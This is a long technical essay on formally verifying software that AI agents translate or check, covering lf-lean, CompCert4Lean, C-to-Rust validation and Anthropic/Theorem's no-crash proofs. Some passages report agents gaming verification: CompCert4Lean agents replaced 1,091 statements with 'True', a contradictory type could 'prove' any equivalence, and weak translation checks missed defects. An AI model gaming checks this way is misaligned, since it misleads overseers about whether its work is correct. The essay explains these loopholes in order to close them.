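The last fault comes from IHP's *The .chiplet assembly file*, which documents a text format for joining several small chips. The format lets authors leave out the unit, but the guide advises them to write it. One of IHP's tools stops if the unit is missing, while another continues, and a design in millimetres could then be mistaken for one in micrometres. Making the unit compulsory would require each author to write one line.

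A notation can also make checking easier by leaving things out. *DADL* (2026) presents a notation for the web services that agents may use. Its basic form has no loops, branches or other program code, so a reviewer can work out every service address that a tool could contact just by reading the file. This can still be hard work, since the file for the code-hosting site GitHub has 2,700 lines and describes 200 tools. Authors who need code can include it under a special flag, and reviewers then examine it separately.

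Other omissions prevent checks for some real faults. Flandre and colleagues' notation can require a policy check before a ban, but it can't express whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a user's post, or whether a tool's action can be undone. For single actions, an article in ACM Queue proposes a stricter check that requires an agent to supply a formal proof that its planned actions are safe before it carries them out. Song's layout files can't yet handle the continuous path of a pipe or cable, so piki can't check a route through a crowded ceiling.

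### Getting a design into the notation

Someone has to write all these facts down. Song's telecom sample, with two racks and their equipment, takes 42 files. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) estimates that describing an eight-step email workflow by hand for SPIN, a general-purpose checker, takes about 60 lines. The paper's tool extracts the workflow automatically from code written for any of four popular agent frameworks. In the email workflow, it found that draft replies to non-urgent messages never reached the sending step. In another case, it found that a review step was missing, which ten random test runs had not revealed because none took the faulty path.

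Automatic extraction saves work, but it can misread the code. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks, Agentproof recognises a human reviewer by the word "human" in the step's name. If the name lacks that word, the tool treats the step as an LLM call and can raise a false alarm. Worse, an LLM step named "humanize_text" would presumably count as human review, so an unsafe workflow could pass. Xavier and colleagues prove that their checks are sound for the extracted workflow, but the proof doesn't cover extraction errors.

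An LLM can also translate a written request into the notation, but as with other fixed formats, correct grammar reveals little about whether the meaning is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of planning problems in which 96.1% of translations were well formed, but GPT-4o got the meaning right only 24.8% of the time and the best specially trained model 34.2%. These models are old, but newer ones still make such errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models often reversed the same if-then statement. A reversal could turn "if the platform bans a user, a person has reviewed the case" into "if a person has reviewed the case, the platform bans the user". Both statements are well formed, and a vote among models that make the same mistake would not reveal it.

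Sometimes a request leaves out a fact needed to translate it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes requirements with phrases like "as soon as possible", which LLMs tend to translate as "eventually". A system that responds after a year would satisfy that version. Only the person who wrote the requirement can supply the time limit, so a translator should ask for it instead of guessing.

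Even a correct translation can go out of date. If a team draws a workflow in Flandre and colleagues' notation and programs the agents separately, someone may later change the program without updating the drawing. The verifier would then keep passing a workflow that the agents no longer follow. A factory that builds equipment directly from Song's files avoids this problem because it uses the same description as the checker.

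### Redesigning systems so that they are easier to check

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, makes a broader case for this approach in *Codesign for Legibility (to AI and Everyone Else)*. When a problem is too hard for an AI system, he suggests changing the problem as well as improving the system, which is the usual response. Many technologies are hard to understand because they developed without any penalty for being so. A more complex machine-learning model can handle them, but it is slower and its answers are harder to guarantee. If engineers simplify the problem, older methods based on logic may be enough, and those can come with proofs.

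Chlipala's best example is the web API. Early programs that needed information from a website had to find it on pages designed for people, which meant interpreting both ordinary language and visual layout. Many site owners then added APIs, which let programs request the same information in a fixed format, so programs that used them no longer had to interpret the pages. He would extend the idea to programming languages that make bugs easier to spot, driverless-vehicle roads that resemble subway tunnels, and AI agents that communicate in something less ambiguous than English.

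*What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) applies similar thinking to the structure of software. In *synchronization*, Jackson and Meng (2026) give the example of a site where deleting a post should also delete its comments and notify the post's author and the commenters. Programmers usually put these steps inside the modules for posts, comments and notifications, so a reader has to search all three to learn what a deletion does. Meng and Jackson instead keep the modules independent and connect them with a separate rule for each consequence. A reviewer or an LLM can then compare the rules directly with the requirements.

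According to Chlipala, the main difficulty is that technology mostly changes in small steps, and people tend to keep a step only if it brings some immediate improvement. Reaching a much clearer design may take several steps that each make the system less practical, so gradual change may never get there. Some people also benefit from complexity because it lets them show their skill.

Web APIs avoided this problem because a company could add one beside its existing pages, and the first programmer to use it benefited at once. Song's notation is harder to adopt. The first engineering firm to use it must describe its parts from scratch, and will probably still have to deliver ordinary three-dimensional models to clients who use nothing else. Agent workflows are easier to change gradually. Developers can already run Agentproof on their current framework, then explicitly mark each human-review step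 so that the tool no longer has to infer the step's purpose from its name.

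## Translating a textbook between proof languages with an automatically derived specification

Song's notation requires engineers to write down facts about every part before a check can run. Someone rewriting an existing program has an easier start, because the old version already describes what the new one should do. The goal is then to verify that the translation means the same thing as the source, a property called equivalence.

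The software-verification company Theorem published *lf-lean* in February 2026. It applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook about functional programming and reasoning about programs that consists largely of code for the proof assistant Rocq. AI agents translated the book's 1,276 statements, including definitions and theorems, into Lean, each with a proof that the translation is equivalent to the original. For most theorems, the agents translated only the claim and not its proof, since the rest of the book doesn't depend on how it was proved.

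### One generator for 1,276 specifications

Theorem uses a *specification generator*, a program that reads a piece of source code and produces the exact claim that a correct translation must satisfy. People review the generator once instead of writing or reviewing a specification for each of the 1,276 translations, so this work doesn't grow with the number of statements. They can then use the generator on other books and programs written in Rocq.

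This works for tasks where "correct" has the same meaning whatever the program is for. Examples are translating a program and making it faster or tidier without changing its results. A request for a new feature fits less well, because the old code doesn't specify how the feature should behave. Theorem argues that much of the work of adding features to large programs also consists of changes that preserve existing behavior, but the rest still needs its own specification.

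Theorem's generator and the software around it are called rocq-dove. A translation goes through five steps:

1. From the Rocq source, rocq-dove derives a theorem which states that the translation is equivalent to the source.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation, using this theorem as a guide.
3. A separate program, rocq-lean-import, converts the compiled Lean back into Rocq.
4. The agent writes a Rocq proof that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
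5. A grader checks the proof. If it fails, the agent revises the translation or the proof and tries again.

The third step converts the Lean definitions into Rocq, because a Rocq theorem can't refer directly to a Lean definition. Both sides are then Rocq definitions and can be compared. The conversion runs in this direction partly by historical accident, but it is also easier this way. Lean reduces recursive functions to a few basic constructions that Rocq can reproduce, while Rocq's more complicated rules for recursion would be harder to reproduce in Lean.

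The importer is an ordinary program that the agents don't control, so they can't make it undo their mistakes. It is still part of the trusted base, because if it misread the Lean code, the proof would be about something other than the translation. The trusted base also includes one extra axiom, that Rocq's ordinary propositions behave like the imported ones. Theorem assumes this because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal and Rocq normally doesn't. According to Theorem, the assumption is consistent with software verification projects.

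The grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the theorem from the first step, and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. It also rejects translations that contradict the source's assumptions when filling in details it leaves out. For example, the source might assume that real numbers exist and obey certain laws, without defining them. If a translation defined the real numbers as an empty type but kept the assumption that at least one exists, the agent could "prove" every equivalence in the book, because anything follows from a contradiction.

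### What counts as the same statement

Strict equality would reject even perfect translations, because Rocq treats datatypes defined in two separate files as different types even if their definitions match word for word.

The usual relaxation is *isomorphism*. Types A and B are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if there are functions "to" from A to B and "from" back to A that undo each other:

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b

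For example, suppose the source defines a type Light with the values red, amber and green, and the translation defines Light′ with red′, amber′ and green′. Matching the colours gives the two functions, "to" and "from". If the translation had a fourth value, off′, no such functions could exist, because "from" would have to send two of the four values to the same light, and "to" could recover only one of them.

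Once the types match, a source value a corresponds to a translated value b if to(a) = b. Functions correspond if they turn corresponding inputs into corresponding outputs. Suppose the source has a function "next" that takes red to green, green to amber and amber to red. If the translated function takes amber′ to green′ instead of red′, the proof fails at amber.

Isomorphism is too loose a test for whether a theorem was translated correctly. In these systems a proposition is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. An isomorphism between two propositions is therefore a pair of functions that turn a proof of either one into a proof of the other and undo each other. If both propositions are true, such functions always exist, because each can ignore its input and return an existing proof, and all proofs of a proposition count as equal. So 1 = 1 is isomorphic to 2 = 2, and "True"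 would count as a translation of every theorem in the book.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how AI agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from Rocq to Lean. The first audit found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to "True". The automatic builds had not revealed this, partly because the main file imported none of the translated modules, so building the "whole project" compiled only that file.

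Theorem closes the loophole with *typewise isomorphism*, which also compares how the types are put together. If the source builds a type F(A, B) out of A and B, the translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), where A ≅ A′ and B ≅ B′. In addition, F and F′ must agree on every other pair of corresponding inputs:

if C ≅ C′ and D ≅ D′, then F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′)

In the theorem next(next(next(red))) = red, F is equality, and its two inputs are the two sides of the equation. A translator could try to have "True" accepted as the translation by choosing an F′ that ignores its inputs and always gives "True". This fails because the condition also covers the inputs red and green, for which F gives the proposition red = green. That proposition is false, so it has no proof and can't be isomorphic to "True". A translator also can't replace 1 = 1 with 2 = 2, because the number 2 doesn't correspond to the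 number 1.

Gross (2026), who led the project, writes in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* that this strict test pushes models towards copying the structure of the Rocq code instead of writing natural Lean, which he calls a "very big" caveat. About 6,000 lines of Rocq became about 25,000 lines of Lean. Theorem suspects that it was easier for models to redefine standard library items than to reuse them, and that awkward constructions and long names made the match easier to prove. *Software Foundations in Lean*, a separate edition of the textbook series written for readers, is a better choice for students and includes a complete *Logical Foundations*.

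### Building on finished translations

More than 90% of the statements depend on at least one earlier statement, and some depend on as many as 61. Theorem estimates that agents would have succeeded less than 20% of the time if they had needed to translate and verify each statement together with everything it depends on. Each additional dependency that an agent had to solve cut the number of successes to about a third. No attempt succeeded with more than nine dependencies at once.

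The agents instead received finished translations of all the dependencies, with their equivalence proofs, and added one statement at a time. An agent translating a theorem about "next" needs to know that "next" and its translation correspond, but not how to prove it. Rocq checks that the new proof uses the earlier result exactly as stated.

This conventional decomposition worked because each part came with a proof of what later parts needed from it. An equivalence proof for a function covers all its inputs, including those that only matter to a theorem many chapters later. The summaries of novels had no such guarantee. An awkward early translation can still make later work harder, since later statements have to use it.

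Agents translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the other 39, six were too difficult for them and 33 depended on those six. People solved the six by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The difficult statements tended to be long. Theorem rated the difficulty of statements by how much computation they took. It classed half of those with 14 to 16 new lines as easy, compared with 13% of those with 17 to 19 and none of those with 20 or more. Dividing the book by dependencies means an agent doesn't have to translate earlier definitions again, but it doesn't shorten long definitions.

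The equivalence proofs come to about 215,000 lines of Rocq, roughly 36 times as many as the source. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

### What the 350-fold speed-up rests on

Theorem claims that its method made the verification more than 350 times faster than doing it by hand, comparing the 15 hours of human work with an estimated 2.5 person-years. At 40 hours a week, 2.5 years is 5,200 hours, or about 350 times 15. Theorem adds three months for writing the translation itself, for an estimated total of 2.75 person-years.

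Nobody translated the book by hand for comparison. The 2.5 years come from earlier projects, such as CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, in which teams verified a median of about 2,558 lines of program per person-year. Theorem writes that it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. The published figure roughly fits the 6,000 lines of source:

| Lines counted | Person-years at 2,558 lines a year | Ratio to 15 hours |
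|---|---|---|
| 6,000 lines of Rocq source | 2.3 | about 330 |
| 25,000 lines of Lean | 9.8 | about 1,400 |
| 215,000 lines of proof | 84 | about 12,000 |

The first row is the most sensible choice because the rate is based on lines of program, not lines of proof. But the earlier teams also had to work out and formally specify what their programs should do, while rocq-dove derived its specifications from the source. The rate may therefore overestimate how long people would need to write equivalence proofs.

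The 15 hours cover only the six statements that people solved by hand. They exclude the time spent building rocq-dove and the software that ran the agents, on a project that credits eleven people. Excluding that time is reasonable if the generator is later used for many other translations, but for a single textbook it greatly understates the human effort. The agents clearly did proof work that would have taken people a long time, but 350 is a rough estimate that depends on what one counts.

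### A larger port without an equivalence proof

CompCert is a much harder test of translation from Rocq to Lean. Wang and colleagues ported about 149,000 lines of Rocq in six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. They proved in Lean that the compiler's assembly code preserves the meaning of the C program, but not that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. If an agent had mistranslated the definition of what a C program means, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong claim.

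The team therefore had agents translate all the definitions and theorem statements first, and compared them with the source in eleven broad rounds of review. Agents began most of the proofs only after this review. Review and repair used about 59% of the project's tokens, though the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third round.

Review still missed some errors. The translation of one theorem about floating-point numbers left out two of its assumptions. Agents discovered this when they tried to prove the theorem and found a counterexample, which Lean confirmed.

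The team also compared the new compiler with the original on 18,807 test programs, and the two produced identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. When the team planted faults in the Lean version, the comparison detected every one at the right stage. But these tests cover only the compiler's behavior. A theorem statement produces no output to compare, so the team relied on reviews to check that the statements were translated faithfully. rocq-dove would check this by proof, but nobody has shown that it can handle a project of this size. In January 2026, Gross wrote that his team was looking into Flocq, the floating-point library that CompCert uses.

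### From C to Rust

Most programs that people want to translate have no proofs. Many are written in C, which lets a faulty program read or write memory it shouldn't. Rust's compiler prevents most such errors, so many teams are trying to translate old C code to Rust with LLMs.

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote a small but exposed part of Linux, the parser that reads a video device's description of its formats. The parser first counts the entries to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads the data again to fill that memory. In 2024, a mismatch between the two passes let the parser write beyond the reserved space, and attackers used this to unlock phones.

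The team copied the C code out of the kernel unchanged and wrote a Rust version with the same interface. A fuzzer then gave both versions the same inputs and compared every field of the results. After one correction, 54,019 runs produced no differences. The original C acts as the oracle, much as GCC did for the C compiler, so it has to be the right version. The two programs once gave different results only because the team had compiled the C without an option that the kernel uses, which changed what happened when a number became too large.

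Agreement on 54,019 inputs doesn't cover the rest, so the team also set out to prove two properties of the Rust version for all inputs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) explains the tools, Charon and Aeneas, which convert the Rust code into Lean functions with three possible outcomes: a normal result, a *panic* (a controlled stop) or a run that never ends. The first property is that every input leads to one of these outcomes and never to undefined behaviour. The team proved this, although Rust already guarantees much of it.

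The second property is that valid input never causes a panic. The team has proved the central part, that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second one writes, but four smaller results still need proofs. An AI prover refuted the team's first version of the counting claim, which looked obviously true but failed if a running total grew too large.

Neither property requires the Rust to do what the C did. A parser that ignored its input and always returned an empty result would satisfy both. The fuzzer would catch such a parser, but comparing the programs on test inputs can miss subtler differences. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined the published output of 11 AI-based translators and found wrong translations from all of them, with 160 separate defects. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations.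 In 81 of these cases, the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect.

One C function computed n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation computed n². For n = 3, they give 15 and 9. According to the translator's records, the function passed two checks. The published version of one check never reached the comparison, because it ran the Rust with n = 12 and the C only with 0 or 1. Even a proper comparison at 0 and 1 would have missed the error, because the formulas agree there. Hassnain recommends testing a check by giving it translations known to be wrong. His test programs caught 20% to 91% of the errors he planted, depending on the translator, so the published translations probably contain more defects than he found.

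Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) show in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* that a proof can also cover every input when a program is translated from C to Rust. C and Rust have no shared formal definition, so the team compiles both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages use. This serves the same purpose as converting Lean back into Rocq. The two programs may still store the same data differently, for instance as a plain array in C and as a structure that points to an array in Rust, so the proof treats both as the same abstract list.

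Kim and colleagues prove *refinement* instead of equivalence:

every behaviour of the Rust program is also a possible behaviour of the C program

The reverse need not hold. If an input causes undefined behaviour in the C program, such as reading outside an array, the Rust program may stop with an error. If the two had to match in both directions, the Rust program would have to reproduce everything that could go wrong in the C program.

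As in lf-lean, the general part of the argument needs human attention only once. The proof is a chain of refinements, and an AI agent has to prove only one link for each new program. Of 519 translated programs, the agents proved 486 correct, at an average of $2.91 each, and found three wrong. The other 30 remained undecided. The programs are small, and each has a single public function.

### When the old program is wrong

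After the fuzzer stopped finding differences in the video parser, Klaus looked at the values that both versions produced and found that one was wrong. The parser computes the size of a video frame in bytes as

bits per pixel × width × height / 8

but stores the product before the division as a 32-bit number. With 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 × 8,192 pixels, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0. The parser then records a frame size of zero instead of about 537 million bytes. The Rust version faithfully did the same. Klaus found no way to use the error to corrupt memory, but a zero size can make the video driver fail. No number of further comparisons would have revealed it, and a proof of equivalence would have certified that the Rust version preserved it.

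Hassnain's target is agreement with the C, so his count of defects includes one case where the Rust gives the right result and the C doesn't. A team that changed the Rust to match the C everywhere would reintroduce the C's bug.

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *Heimdall*, deal with this by limiting where the two programs have to agree. They translate eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and require that

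if an input is safe, the C and Rust programs give the same output

"Safe" here means that every call to the kernel's helper functions succeeds and that memory the program never wrote to reads as zero. One of the C programs sent 84-byte records without clearing them first, and the leftover bytes revealed the kernel's location in memory. Under the second condition, a Rust translation that fixes this leak by clearing the records still counts as equivalent. The team proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent in this sense.

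Other bugs also affect safe inputs. Two C programs gave a function the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of a 16-byte name, so they cut off long names. A correct Rust version behaves differently in normal use, so the equivalence check fails. An LLM then judges whether the difference comes from a bad translation or an old bug. Bad translations go back for repair, while a suspected bug stops the process so a developer can look at it. Someone must then fix the C program and repeat the comparison to get a proof. The method found nine bugs in real programs, and developers have fixed eight of them. The LLM's judgement is a weak point, because if it mistakes an old bug for a bad translation, the repair step may copy the bug into the Rust, and the equivalence check will then pass.

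Even a reference written to define correct behaviour can be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which an AI system turns a description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of the findings. Equivalence is also uninformative when nothing can satisfy either specification, for example when one asks for a number that is both above 5 and below 3 and the other asks for an odd multiple of 4.

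Equivalence is therefore a good target when people trust the old version or need to keep its behaviour, as with a textbook that many readers have checked. If the old program may be wrong, some of the claims should be independent of it. Klaus and colleagues do this for cryptographic code by comparing it with definitions from a library of formal mathematics. For the video parser, both the C and the Rust versions would have violated, for example, the claim that the recorded frame size equals the true product divided by 8 whenever the parser accepts a description.

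## Proving that no input crashes a program

The fuzzer missed the wrong frame size in the video parser because it only compared the new program with the old one. A claim that doesn't refer to an old program avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what to claim. In formal verification, the usual choice is a functional specification, which states what each part of a program must do for every input. A much smaller claim is that no input crashes the program, which takes little work to write because it is the same for almost any program.

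In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem applied this claim on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Carlini and Gross, who led the C compiler and textbook projects, took part.

### The cost of a full specification

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the standard example of the usual method. Its developers wrote an exact description of what the kernel should do and proved that their C code does it. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

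Few projects have the resources for this, and writing the proof is only part of the work. A full specification for a library that reads images would have to state which pixels every valid file produces and how the library handles every kind of damaged file. Someone would then have to confirm that the specification is right.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification common by writing the proofs. He argues that it doesn't matter if an LLM invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The hard part is then the specification. Anthropic and Theorem got their specification from tests that developers had already written.

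### Fuzz tests and their harnesses

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. It can't run a library directly, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. Developers therefore write a *harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. According to HelpMeTest's *OSS-Fuzz*, a harness should always behave the same way on the same input, and each test should take only microseconds.

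The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. Developers usually compile the harness with checks that stop it as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because such errors often have no visible effect at first.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs harnesses continuously for open-source projects. By May 2025, it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*. But a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. At 10,000 tests a second, trying every five-byte input would take about three and a half years.

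### From a harness to a theorem

Suppose, as an invented example, that a parser reads a name from a message. The first byte gives the length of the name, and the name follows. The parser has 64 bytes of memory for the name. If the stated length is more than 64, or more than the number of bytes that follow, it rejects the message and returns an empty name. Otherwise it copies the name into the reserved memory. A harness for it could look like this:

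```
harness(message):
    name = parse(message)
    assert length(name) <= 64
    exit normally
```

The *assertion* in the third line stops the program with an error if the condition is false. After a day of fuzzing without a crash, the developers know that

for every message x that the fuzzer tried, the harness exits normally

The theorem keeps the harness and changes the range of messages:

for every message x shorter than 64 MB, the harness exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion

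In logical notation, with P for the compiled harness and |x| for the length of x, this is

∀x ( |x| < 64 MB → Safe(P, x) )

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if … then". The number of messages the formula covers has more than 150 million digits.

"Safe" describes what happens in a mathematical model of a computer, so the claim depends on that model as well as on the harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions, which would apply to the name parser as follows:

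| Condition | What it means for the name parser |
|---|---|
| A particular entry point | The claim covers this harness and the code it runs |
| Input under 64 MB | Longer messages may do anything |
| Normal exit | The program finishes without crashing; read literally, this also rules out running forever |
| No memory error | The parser never reads past the end of the message or writes past the 64 reserved bytes |
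| No failed assertion | The name is never longer than 64 bytes |
| Single-threaded static program | Only one sequence of instructions runs, and all library code is inside the program file |
| Modelled Linux and a fixed amount of memory | The operating system answers requests as the model says |
| RISC-V | The instructions are those of one family of processors |

Because of the size limit, the theorem doesn't cover some real bugs. For example, a program that counts the bytes of its input in a 32-bit number could satisfy the theorem and still go wrong after 4 GB. The fixed amount of memory matters because programs sometimes don't check whether a request for memory succeeded. Such a program could be safe with the modelled amount and crash on a device with less.

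### How a proof covers inputs that nobody tries

The name parser copies one byte at a time. Let n be the stated length and i the number of bytes copied so far. Before each copy, an invariant holds:

i < n, n ≤ 64, and n is at most the number of bytes after the first

The reserved memory has positions 0 to 63, and the parser writes the next byte to position i. Since i < n ≤ 64, this position is inside the reserved memory. The last part of the invariant shows that the byte the parser reads is inside the message. After the copy, i increases by one. Either the parser has finished or i is still less than n, so the invariant holds for the next copy too. This argument works for messages of any length and content.

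Suppose the programmer had mistakenly allowed lengths up to 65. The proof still requires i < 64, but the parser's check now guarantees only i < 65. The proof therefore fails for i = 64, which occurs when the first byte is 65 and at least 65 bytes follow. That message makes the parser write one byte too many. Trying to prove a false claim can thus reveal an input that refutes it. But a proof attempt can also fail when the program is correct, for instance because the prover has overlooked a fact that an earlier part of the program guarantees.

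A proof about a real library needs such an argument for every loop and function that the harness runs, so it still has to be divided into lemmas. Claude could choose these lemmas itself, because Rocq checks that they are true and that together they establish the theorem. People only have to review the theorem about the harness and the model behind it, not whether each lemma describes its function's purpose.

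### Why the proofs concern machine code

Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025) point out that many verified programs still rely on an unverified compiler and on machine-level code that programmers inserted by hand. If the compiler makes a mistake, as Claude's C Compiler did on some programs from fuzzers, a proof about the library's C code remains valid, but the program that runs is wrong.

The software that supports a program while it runs can also contain bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had verified in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses but the zlib proof didn't cover.

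Anthropic and Theorem avoided the first problem by proving their claims about the compiled RISC-V instructions. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, because the proof covers the instructions it produced. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian site OpenNET, notes that this approach also saves developers from rewriting existing code in a language designed for verification.

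The trusted base instead includes a model of the machine. It defines each instruction as a change to the processor's registers and memory, which is simpler than defining everything a C program can mean. It must also describe Linux, because programs get input and memory through the operating system. Mistakes in the description of Linux could be hard to notice. For example, Linux sometimes delivers only part of a file at a time. If the model always delivered the whole file at once, a program that mishandled partial deliveries would pass in the model but fail on a real computer.

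A proof about machine code also applies to only one program file. If the developers change compilers, or even compiler settings, the instructions change and the theorem has to be proved again for the new file. There are other ways to close the gap between source code and processor:

- seL4's developers first proved their C code correct and later extended the proof to the instructions. microkerneldude (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced this extension for RISC-V.
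- A team can prove its C code correct and compile it with CompCert, whose own proof covers the translation.
- zkSecurity describes a project without any compiler, in which AI agents write RISC-V assembly code directly and prove it correct in Lean.

The first two still require a proof about the source code, and the last requires new code. Working on the compiled file is sensible for old libraries that nobody intends to rewrite.

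### 239 harnesses and 180 million lines of proof

Claude proved the no-crash claim for 239 harnesses from the 123 libraries, all of which were already part of OSS-Fuzz. The proofs total 180 million lines of Rocq code, an average of about 750,000 lines per harness (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program file with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

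One of the examples is cJSON, a small library that reads and writes the data format JSON. The difference from seL4 is striking:

| | seL4 | cJSON example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The code does what a full description of the kernel requires | The harness doesn't crash on any input under 64 MB |
| Length of the C code | 8,700 lines | 391 lines |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | About 630,000 lines |
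| Lines of proof per line of C | 23 | About 1,600 |

The weaker claim has the longer proof, partly because a line of C can become many instructions. The program file also contains the parts of the C standard library that the harness needs, and the proof has to cover those too. An LLM also has much less reason to keep a proof short than a person writing one by hand. The extra length adds computing time but no human review.

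According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. This can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, because the claim is much weaker and Anthropic's post credits 15 people. But the project shows how much work people can avoid by changing the claim. With full specifications, they would have had to describe the correct behaviour of 123 different libraries before Claude could prove anything.

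Proofs sometimes failed because of a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared repairs for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. If a bug makes the harness crash on even one input under 64 MB, the theorem is false, and no sound checker will accept a proof of it.

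In some cases, Claude patched a library and then proved the claim for the patched version, so the proof guarantees nothing for anyone still using the old one. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for harnesses that needed no changes, along with specifications for some that Claude could not prove. These unproved harnesses may contain bugs, or their proofs may have been too difficult, so the count of 123 successes doesn't give a success rate.

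### What a program can do wrong without crashing

As with the video parser, a name parser that always returned an empty result would satisfy the theorem, so finding output that is well-formed but wrong requires a separate check.

Developers can cover part of this gap by writing better assertions in their harnesses, which would strengthen a later proof. Suppose a harness for a compression library compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original. A fuzzer checks this only on the inputs it tries, while a proof would guarantee that compression loses nothing for any input under the size limit. The proof still wouldn't guarantee that the compressed file is smaller or that other programs can open it, but it would guarantee much more than the absence of crashes, and the assertion takes only one extra line.

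The theorem also covers only the code that the harness runs. If a library can read and write files but the harness only reads them, the writing functions may still contain bugs. A harness may also use only the default settings, or exit immediately on inputs longer than 1,000 bytes to keep the tests fast. In the latter case, the theorem is still true for inputs up to 64 MB, but for those over 1,000 bytes it shows only that the harness exits safely.

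Automatically written harnesses can reach more functions. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes Autoharness, which generated 16,748 harnesses for Rust's standard library. A verifier ran the harnesses on *symbolic* inputs, which stand for all possible values at once, and 11,970 (71%) passed. A function checked separately may fail on a value that the rest of the library never gives it, so a failed check doesn't always reveal a bug that users could encounter.

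A proof that holds for a single sequence of instructions can fail when a program runs several threads. Suppose the name parser reads the length byte once to check it and again before it copies the name. With one thread, both readings give the same number. If another thread can change the message in between, the length may be 60 during the check and 200 during the copy, and the parser writes far past its reserved memory. OpenNET's list of risks that the proofs don't cover also includes faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads library code when it starts.

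The choice of processor matters too, since most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. Many memory errors come from mistakes in the C code, such as a missing length check, and would probably appear on every processor, so a RISC-V proof is good evidence that such mistakes are absent. It is weaker evidence against errors that depend on the compiler or that occur in code a library uses only on certain processors.

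Because the result depends on so many conditions, calling a library "formally verified" can easily mislead people. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says that people use the phrase to mean many different things, so hearing it doesn't make him confident in a system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. The Anthropic and Theorem project supports both points. Its claim is precise and useful, but it is much better described as "239 harnesses don't crash under these conditions" than as "123 libraries are verified".

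### Proving more than the absence of crashes

The project also tried two stronger claims. One was that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. The standard covers details that a no-crash proof ignores. For example, a zlib file begins with two bytes, a and b, for which

256a + b must be a multiple of 31

The bytes 120 and 156 pass the check because 256 × 120 + 156 = 30,876, which is 31 × 996. If the second byte is 157 instead, a decompressor must report an error. A decompressor that continued anyway might never crash, but it would violate the standard.

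This kind of claim requires someone to translate the standard's English text into formal definitions, which become part of the trusted base. zlib is a good candidate because, unlike most libraries, it has a standard that is short, exact and independent of any one program.

The other claim concerned an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language. Claude wrote it in Rust and used Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code meets a specification, to show that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

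Such a proof can't show that the formal description matches the real CPython, so the project also ran both interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 disagreements. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases.

The proof shows that the new interpreter matches the description, and the tests compare the interpreter with CPython. If the proof is sound, any difference between the interpreter and CPython must come from the description or from something in the trusted base, so the tests can also reveal mistakes in the description.

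### Extending the method to x86

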